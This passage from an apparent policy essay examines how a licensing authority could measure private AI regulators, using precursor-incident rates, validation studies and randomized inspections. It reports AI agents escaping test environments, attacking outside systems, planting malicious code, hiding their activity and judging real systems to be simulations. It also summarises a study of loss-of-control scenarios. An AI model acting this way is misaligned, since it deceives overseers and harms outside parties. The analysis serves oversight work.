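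Any of the six possible rankings of the three incidents could be right. With the first guesses, the Hugging Face breach makes up 63% of the combined risk and the open-source attempt 13%. If the first guess was ten times too high for the breach and ten times too low for the open-source attempt, their shares become 4% and 80%. If each incident had fallen under a different licensed regulator, the authority could punish any of the three, depending on whose estimates it used.

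All three incidents share the 2% in the last step, so changing it would not affect their ranking. The authority could therefore compare similar incidents without knowing how often malicious code leads to a catastrophe. It could not use this method to compare a hacking incident with one involving biological weapons.

A tenfold error is quite possible because agents can try again, and a 5% chance of approval becomes 40% over ten independent attempts. Agents can also adapt. When people challenged the malicious code in public, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A nuclear model doesn't need to account for this kind of adaptation, because a broken pump can't change its approach.

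*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that experts often disagree about the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers in them, so the shape of the tree above is also open to dispute. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) distinguishes pathways that cause harm directly from "precursor pathways", which weaken the defences first. AISI's open internet connection could be part of a precursor pathway, but the tree leaves it out because the tree starts when the agent submits the code. The review recommends that outside reviewers map the pathways to harm themselves and compare the result with the developer's version. A licensing authority could similarly have two teams score each incident separately, and give little weight to any incident on which their scores differ greatly.

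AI has one advantage over nuclear power here, because investigators can run the agent again. They could restart it 100 times from the moment before it submitted the code, in a sealed copy of the same environment. If it submitted the code in 30 runs, the estimated chance would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 21% to 40%. After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of these attacks fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

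According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Rerunning the agent could help answer that, but investigators would still have to guess how reliable human barriers are, such as how often a tired maintainer approves bad code.

### A first test of prediction

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested whether cheap measurements can predict more serious failures. They gave 13 models 29 sets of tasks and combined the results into a single score:

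score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × evasion of monitoring

Misaligned motive includes a model's tendency to seek power or protect itself from shutdown. The researchers multiplied the three factors because they expect a model to be dangerous only if it has all of them.

They then ran the models through 400 longer simulations, 20 versions of each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory could shut down a competing program and pass this off as routine maintenance. A run counted as a failure only if the agent completed the harmful act and a monitoring model did not catch it.

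Models with higher capability scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to 0.57 across individual pairs of model and scenario, which means that capability scores accounted for about a third of the variation. For example, Gemini 3 Pro failed more often than GPT-5.2, although their capability scores were similar.

This is a better result than injury rates or airline incident rates achieved, but simulated failures are much easier to predict than real ones. With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Even that interval is too narrow, because five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and probably share many traits.

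The researchers also built each scenario around one motive, one capability and one form of evasion from the same list they used for the score, so some agreement between the score and the scenario results was likely. In at least one scenario, the agent had instructions to keep a hidden copy of malicious code, so the failures there reflect obedience to bad instructions as well as any motive of the model's own. A licensing authority would need to forecast outcomes that occur in real use after the score is calculated, and none of these outcomes were of that kind.

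### Why a catastrophe might not fit the pattern

No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is nothing to calibrate a score against. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats as an open research question which minor deviations warn of severe ones, and which indicators would distinguish them from other minor deviations. A year of incidents has given researchers more cases to study, but all were far less severe than a catastrophe.

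Models also change faster than anyone can collect data about them. Suppose a regulator's clients halve their models' unauthorised actions in a year, but better hacking skills make each action four times as likely to end in disaster. The risk of disaster would double even though there were fewer actions. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough.

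A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Researchers usually worry that it will behave well during the test and badly afterwards, but in Anthropic's incidents the models more often mistook real companies for parts of an exercise. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, where publishing the package would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. But Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and did not stop. Test results can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, and the size of the error may differ between models.

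Some harms would give no warning that these measures could detect. The external review of DeepMind's safety case points out that "mundane unreliability" could cause severe harm. A model running a chemical plant could make a mistake without having broken any rule beforehand.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to predict from precursors. A terrorist group could get help with a weapon through a series of ordinary-looking questions without raising the rate of unauthorised actions, because the model would be doing what its user asked. The number of refused requests might even fall as attackers learned to phrase them better. Averages are also misleading. If nine developers' filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and a tenth developer's filter stops 50%, the average is 94%, but a determined attacker will use the tenth model. Huang and colleagues leave deliberate human misuse out of their framework,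 and the three July incidents don't help predict it either.

### Failures that recur

Precursors are still worth investigating despite these problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had spent two months using the same server to communicate and reach the internet. As at the Texas City refinery, the earlier events were part of the causal path to the later one, and a thorough investigation of them could have made the attack less likely. But as with the indicators proposed after Davis-Besse, an authority would still need to know how often similar alerts were not followed by a severe outcome.

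Failures also repeat from one developer to another. Bouke's 22 incidents include cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Moonshot AI. In 19 of them, an environment that should have been isolated had a route to the internet. In 13, the agent continued when it should have stopped or asked for help. If developers keep failing in the same way, an authority can learn from one developer's failures which safeguards to test at the others.

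Some of this repetition comes from one contractor, Irregular, whose test environments were involved in at least five of the 22 incidents, at three developers. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites a European rule for the financial sector under which related computer incidents with the same root cause count together. An authority for AI should copy this rule, because otherwise one contractor's mistake could make several regulators look bad at once.

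Mythos 5's behaviour is a more persuasive example. Anthropic identified the malicious package on July 24. The unsanctioned behaviour in AISI's exercise, mostly by the same model, began the next day and included another attempt to plant malicious code in public software. Anthropic published its findings on July 30. The first incident would have been a useful warning of the second only if AISI had heard about it within hours.

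Supporters can also point out that lesser harms are common enough to back-test a measure, that is, to check whether it would have predicted past events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) found 698 reports over five months of AI systems behaving in ways related to scheming, such as deceiving their users. Monthly reports rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while general discussion of scheming grew by a factor of 1.7, so greater public interest probably explains only part of the rise.

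Neither collection has a denominator, such as total hours of use. If people used agents five times as much at the end of the period as at the start, the rate of scheming per hour might not have changed. Official definitions also differ, even on whether a near miss is an incident, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage, and says that comparing incidents across a whole population requires a common classification and reporting system.

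Back-testing on lesser harms is most convincing when severe harms would happen through the same process. For example, an agent that breaks out of a test environment and steals a password could do much more damage with better skills and a different target, but a chatbot that gives a child bad advice has little in common with a biological attack. A licensing authority could therefore reasonably use precursors to judge how well regulators handle containment and monitoring, and rely on direct tests for misuse.

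### A validation study

A government could find out within a few years whether the five measures predict real incidents. It would need the cooperation of several developers, or a law requiring it, and an independent team with access to their records. The study could work as follows:

1. Before anyone collects data, the team defines an unauthorised action, an agent-hour and four levels of severity. Level 1 is a blocked attempt. Level 2 is an action that crosses a boundary inside the developer's own systems. Level 3 affects an outsider's systems or data, and Level 4 causes serious injury or large financial loss.
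2. At the start of each six-month period, the team measures all five indicators for every model in the study. It locks the results away together with a forecast of the number of incidents at each level.
3. During the period, other investigators collect incidents from victims, whistleblowers and random samples of logs as well as from developers. They assign severity levels without knowing the scores, and count incidents with the same cause as one.
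4. The team compares its forecasts with what happened, per agent-hour and for similar kinds of work. It also checks whether the five measures forecast better than two simple alternatives, the model's general capability and the developer's past number of incidents.
5. The team repeats the comparison on developers and models whose data it did not use to build the forecast.

How long the study takes depends on how often incidents are found. Suppose models with bad scores have twice the Level 3 rate of models with good scores, and each group works the same number of hours. The study would then need about 70 Level 3 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bouke's search found 22 incidents of all kinds in 21 months. At that rate, collecting 70 would take five and a half years, by which time the models would be very different. If mandatory reports and log samples revealed 100 separate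 Level 3 incidents a year, the study would need less than nine months of data. A study of Level 2 incidents, which are probably more common, could be faster.

The study should also test whether improving a score prevents incidents. Developers could add a safeguard, such as stronger isolation from the internet, to groups of similar agents in random order. Suppose agents with the safeguard break out half as often in tests. If they also cause about half as many Level 3 incidents as the agents still waiting for it, the authority has good reason to reward regulators that require the safeguard. If incidents barely fall, the agents may have found another way out, as agents did at OpenAI on July 8.

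Level 4 incidents will, with luck, be too rare to test the measures against. The authority can still check how well the measures predict incidents as severity increases. If they predict Levels 1, 2 and 3 about equally well, it is reasonable to give them some weight for Level 4. If they predict blocked attempts but not break-ins at other companies, the authority should not use them to forecast anything worse.

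## How much of a good score belongs to the regulator?

Even if a validation study found that precursor rates predict serious incidents, low rates among a regulator's clients would not show that the regulator had made those clients safer. It may have signed up developers that were already safe.

### Four parts of one number

A developer's rate of precursor events can be written as a sum:

observed rate = developer effect + regulator effect + industry-wide change + chance

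The **developer effect** is the rate the company would have had at the start under an average regulator. It depends on the company's engineers and managers and on the tasks it gives its agents. The **regulator effect** is the difference between the company's rate under this regulator and its rate under an average one. **Industry-wide change** moves every developer's rate at once, as a better containment tool would if everyone bought it. ICAO's chart of projected accidents does not separate this from the effect of its audits. **Chance** is whatever remains. If a developer's expected rate is 40 events per million agent-hours, the count for a million hours has a standard deviation of about six even if that rate stays the same.

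When a developer reports 31 events per million agent-hours, the licensing authority sees only that total, which might be the sum of a developer effect of 40, a regulator effect of −5, an industry-wide change of −8 and bad luck of +4.

The sum is a simplification, because a regulator may do more for one client than for another. Cameran, Campa and Francis (2022), in *The Relative Importance of Auditor Characteristics Versus Client Factors*, studied companies listed in the UK. They found that the audit firm helped to explain audit quality even after allowing for differences between clients, but that quality also differed between offices and partners of the same firm. Similarly, a private AI regulator with one excellent team might deserve credit for one developer's good score but not for another's.

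### Developers choose their regulator

If every developer stays with the regulator it first chose, no amount of data can separate the developer effect from the regulator effect. Suppose regulator A's clients average 20 events and regulator B's average 30. This could happen if the clients are equally careful and A prevents 10 more events per client than B. It could also happen if A's clients would average 15 fewer events than B's under the same regulator, but A prevents 5 fewer events per client than B.

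Developers' choice of regulator can bias the score in either direction. A developer with a good safety record might choose a strict regulator because it can easily meet strict rules, which would make the regulator look better than it is. The regulator would look worse than it is if a developer recovering from a scandal chose it to restore its reputation.

American banks have long been able to choose their supervisor, because a bank's charter determines who supervises it. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) mentions the mortgage lender Countrywide, which moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Its previous supervisors had been scrutinising its property appraisals and criticising a type of mortgage. A supervisor that attracts lenders like Countrywide will have poor results partly because of the lenders themselves.

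Overseers can also select their clients. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industries' averages, but firms need a below-average rate to join and to stay. In testimony to Congress in 2012, the economist David Levine asked his audience to suppose that 100 firms with average injury rates adopt the programme's methods, and that the methods do nothing. After two years some firms have lower rates by luck, and only those can join. The members' rates will then be low and will have fallen since they adopted the methods. A private regulator that dropped clients after a bad year would get a similarly flattering record.

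### Comparing changes instead of levels

The authority can remove any fixed difference between developers by comparing how much their rates changed. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Here are invented rates per million agent-hours for two regulators' clients:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A's clients | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Regulator B's clients | 40 | 26 | −14 |

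A's clients improved by 6 points more than B's. In relative terms, A's clients ended at 50% of their old rate and B's at 65%. The ratio of the two is 0.50 / 0.65, or about 0.77, so A's clients did about 23% better.

The subtraction also removes industry-wide change, as long as it affected both groups equally. But it only compares A with B. If each regulator had cut its clients' rates by 10 points, the result would be the same as if neither had cut them at all.

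The 6-point gap could also be due to chance. Even if events are independent, it is statistically significant at the 5% level only if each group logged at least about 13 million agent-hours in each period.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption that the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount if the regulators had been equally good. Nobody can check this directly, because that would require observing A's clients under B. The authority can check whether the groups' rates moved together in earlier years, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

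A safety advance at one developer is enough to break the assumption. Suppose A has three clients with equal agent-hours. Without A's help, researchers at one of them invent a better way to confine agents, and its rate falls from 40 to 8. The other two clients' rates fall to 26, like those of B's clients. The average for A's clients is then (8 + 26 + 26) / 3 = 20, so A gets credit for 6 points of improvement it didn't cause. The authority could recalculate the gap leaving out one developer at a time, and here the gap would vanish when the inventor was left out. But with so few clients, this check would also remove much of a real effect if that effect was largest at one company.

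The choice of scale also matters. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that trends parallel in ordinary units generally won't be parallel in logarithms, which measure proportional change. In the example, the scale doesn't affect the verdict because both groups started at 40. But if A's clients had started at 80 and fallen to 58, the verdict would depend on the scale. With B's 14-point drop, they would have reached 66, so A would look 8 points better. With B's 35% drop, they would have reached 52, so A would look 6 points worse.

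*When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the choice of scale doesn't matter only under conditions that are often restrictive when the groups were not assigned at random. The authority should at least choose the scale before it sees the results, because otherwise each regulator will argue for the scale that suits it.

### Banks that alternate between supervisors

A developer that changes regulators is more informative, since the same company appears under both. If one developer's rate rises by 6 points relative to developers that didn't switch after it moves from regulator A to B, and another's falls by 6 after it moves from B to A, the regulators probably differ. If both developers improve, they may simply have switched after an unusually bad year. Levine pointed out that workplace injury rates usually fall soon after a spike, so an inspection that follows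 a spike may get credit for a fall that would have happened anyway.

It would be better if developers didn't decide when to switch. US banking comes close to this. Since the mid-1990s, most state-chartered banks have alternated between a state supervisor and a federal one, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both apply the same rules and grade banks from 1 (best) to 5. Agarwal and colleagues compared the grades the two supervisors gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

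Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of downgrades to grade 3 or worse, but only 45% of upgrades. Because the law fixed the rotation, federal supervisors are very unlikely to have kept arriving just as banks got into trouble.

Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervision. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to supervisors making banks address problems, including by recording losses they had put off. Ranking supervisors by their banks' reported bad loans would therefore have penalized the stricter one.

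The study also found that banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were more lenient than their federal counterparts. This suggests that the difference in strictness matters, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison of grades, because state supervisors were more lenient where unemployment was high, and high unemployment hurts banks whoever supervises them. The 2013 draft said that inconsistent supervision makes regulation less effective, but the version published in 2014 says only that it "may" do so.

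American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* reports that state regulators disputed some of the data and objected that two of the four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System, one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. That is a good reason to want an independent replication, though the authors did not control the rotation.

Rotation would work less well for measuring how much an AI regulator reduces incidents. A containment system that regulator A demanded will still be in place when regulator B takes over, so B's results will include part of A's effect. Developers might also tidy up before a strict regulator's turn, and the study found some signs that banks did. Rotation is more useful for comparing what regulators notice. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than a thousand NRC inspections to study both how prone each plant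 was to violations and how much detection rates varied between inspectors.

Like the random assignment of auditors in Gujarat, compulsory rotation would also end much of the competition for clients.

### What random inspections achieved

The authority could also phase regulation in by lottery, with two developers starting in January, two in July and two the following January. Developers not yet regulated would serve as a comparison group. Illinois can't make this comparison because its audit requirement takes effect for every covered developer on the same day.

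Workplace safety offers the best evidence on random inspections. California's safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not chosen:

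| Outcome | Reduction after inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 9.4% | 2.1% to 17.7% |
| Cost of injuries | 26% | 8.3% to 51.3% |

The study found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales or drove firms out of business, and some evidence that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' injury logs because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, so a workplace can appear to become more dangerous after an inspection. Levine gave the example of very large factories, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. Inspectors' own methods can have the same effect. *Inspection technology, detection, and compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2014) found that Florida restaurant inspectors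 detected 11% more violations when the state gave them a handheld device that reminded them of about 1,000 possible violations.

The California study was less like a clinical trial than Levine told Congress. According to a US Department of Labor review, the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the draw for inspection but were not selected, so they had to use uninspected firms in the same industries and regions as a comparison group. The review therefore rates the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as "moderate", although the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand.

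A larger study of federal inspections properly randomised which workplaces were chosen. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces. Over about four years, being chosen for inspection led to 3% fewer injuries that kept people off work, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of statistical significance. The estimated reduction was 4% for workplaces that inspectors visited.

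*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the effect of each inspection in the same federal programme at 9% over five years. The higher figure covers a longer period and probably also adjusts for OSHA's later inspections of about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery had not chosen.

Inspections therefore probably prevent injuries, but researchers needed thousands of workplaces to estimate a modest effect, and they were comparing inspection with no inspection. The difference between two competent regulators is likely to be smaller.

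Random selection can also prevent fewer injuries than targeting. Johnson and colleagues calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by sending inspectors where they would help most. But they used the results of random selection to work out where inspectors would help most, so an authority might reasonably choose some inspections at random and target the rest.

### Six developers and twenty possible splits

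Suppose a market has six frontier developers, and the authority assigns three to regulator A and three to regulator B by lot. There are only 20 ways to do this:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

Suppose the rates of A's clients then fall by 22, 20 and 18 points, and those of B's clients by 16, 14 and 12. In a permutation test, the analyst assumes that the regulators make no difference, so each developer's rate would have fallen by the same amount under either one. She calculates the gap between the groups for all 20 splits and counts how many gaps are at least as large as the real one. Only the real split has a gap that large, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

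This p-value is the smallest the test can give. It would still be 0.05 if A's clients had eliminated every event, or if each developer had logged a thousand times as many hours. A two-sided test, which allows for either regulator being better, cannot go below 0.10. If two developers swapped results, so that A's clients improved by 22, 20 and 16, the one-sided p-value would rise to 0.10.

Even a good regulator will often fail this test. If A's advantage were as large as one standard deviation of the differences between developers, its three clients would have the three largest improvements only about a quarter of the time. A regulator with a single client is in a worse position, because there are only six possible assignments, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.17.

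More developers would help a great deal. Splitting ten developers into two groups of five allows 252 assignments and a minimum p-value of 0.004. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market, notes that the market's size depends on whether it covers many kinds of AI company or only the few that build general-purpose systems. The authority could also hold a new lottery each year. With six developers, two years of lotteries would allow 20 × 20 = 400 possible sequences of assignments, but the first regulator's influence would have to wear off before the second year's measurements began.

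Another option is to assign individual models or incident files to regulators at random, since one developer may have dozens. But improvements spread within a company. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found that a randomly chosen inspection reduced serious injury rates by 2.2% at the same firm's other workplaces, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. If regulator A makes a developer repair its containment for one model, the repair may well protect the models that regulator B checks. Random assignment of cases can still show which regulator finds more problems in similar files, but it would understate any difference in how much the regulators reduce incidents.

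### When one regulator's methods help everyone

Spillovers between companies are harder to handle because they shrink the better regulator's measured advantage. In the difference-in-differences example, B's clients improved from 40 to 26. Part of that improvement may have come from a test that A invented and B copied, without which B's clients would have reached only 32. In that case, A's true advantage was 12 points, since its own clients ended at 20, and its test also improved the result for B's clients by 6 points. The comparison credits A with only 6 points in total. If B had copied everything A did, A would get no credit.

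The 2017 study detected no spillover from OSHA inspections to other firms nearby. But the press releases that OSHA issued from 2009 about workplaces that broke the rules did improve compliance at other workplaces. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to match the effect of a single press release.

Methods for testing AI should spread more easily than factory repairs. Hadfield and Clark expect private regulators to develop red-teaming protocols and benchmarks, which a rival can adopt as soon as it sees them. Regulators would have another reason to keep good tests secret if they were compared with their rivals. The authority could reduce this incentive by recording who devised each method and crediting them when others adopt it.

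### Problems found first and fixes caused

The authority can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring things closer to the regulator's own work. For each serious problem at a developer, it could record whether the developer, the regulator or an outsider found it first.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, applied this idea to a set of nuclear plants in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*. It said that the plants' internal auditors had identified none of the more than 200 problems reported in one year. This criticizes the auditors more directly than a high accident rate would, though other staff may have found some of the problems before the auditors could.

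The group also argued that NRC inspectors should in theory find nothing, because the owners should find everything. A simple count of first discoveries would therefore penalise a regulator with diligent clients. The authority could instead look only at the problems that the developer missed:

| | Found by developer | Found by regulator | Found by outsiders | Regulator's share of missed problems |
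|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A | 40 | 8 | 2 | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Regulator B | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 of 40 (50%) |

B found more than twice as many problems as A, but half of the problems that B's clients missed also got past B and reached outsiders. The share doesn't count problems that nobody has found, and A's ten may have been harder to spot because its clients had already caught the easy ones. A developer could also save up known problems so that a friendly regulator gets credit for finding them. To prevent this, the authority could have developers file a sealed list of known problems before each assessment.

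The authority will find it harder to establish whether the regulator caused a fix, because the developer may have been planning it anyway. For minor problems, the authority could run an experiment in which the regulator reports a random half immediately and the other half a month later. If developers fixed 70% of the first group within that month and 30% of the second, the reports caused about 40 fixes per 100 problems reported. Nobody should delay reporting a dangerous problem for an experiment, so this method can measure the regulator's influence only on minor ones.

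### Is attribution necessary at all?

Some would say that the authority doesn't need to know who deserves the credit, because the public is at risk from a developer's total rate of dangerous events, whatever the cause. The authority could set a ceiling, say 30 events per million agent-hours, and require every regulator to keep its clients below it. Hadfield and Clark describe metric thresholds of this kind that licensed regulators must meet. The authority would need no control group and could judge a regulator within months. If regulators refused to take on any developer they couldn't bring below the ceiling, and developers were not allowed to operate without a regulator, the most dangerous company would have to stop, which defenders of the ceiling can fairly call a success.

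The ceiling can penalise a regulator for taking on a difficult client, even if the client improves. Suppose regulator A takes on a developer with 60 events and brings it down to 35, while regulator B takes on one with 15 and lets it rise to 25. A exceeds the ceiling and loses its licence, while B keeps its own. A's client then has to find a new regulator, possibly B, which has shown no sign of being able to help. Other regulators will learn to avoid difficult clients, including those they could have improved. Also, if developers start giving their agents harder tasks and every rate rises by 10 points, several regulators may exceed the ceiling at once without having done anything differently.

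Hadfield and Clark want governments to evaluate "the outcomes achieved by private regulators", and a regulator has not achieved a low rate that its client already had. The ceiling is a better rule for developers than for regulators. An authority could stop a company with 35 events from running its agents without deciding who is at fault, but before taking away A's licence it would need to know that A had started from 60.
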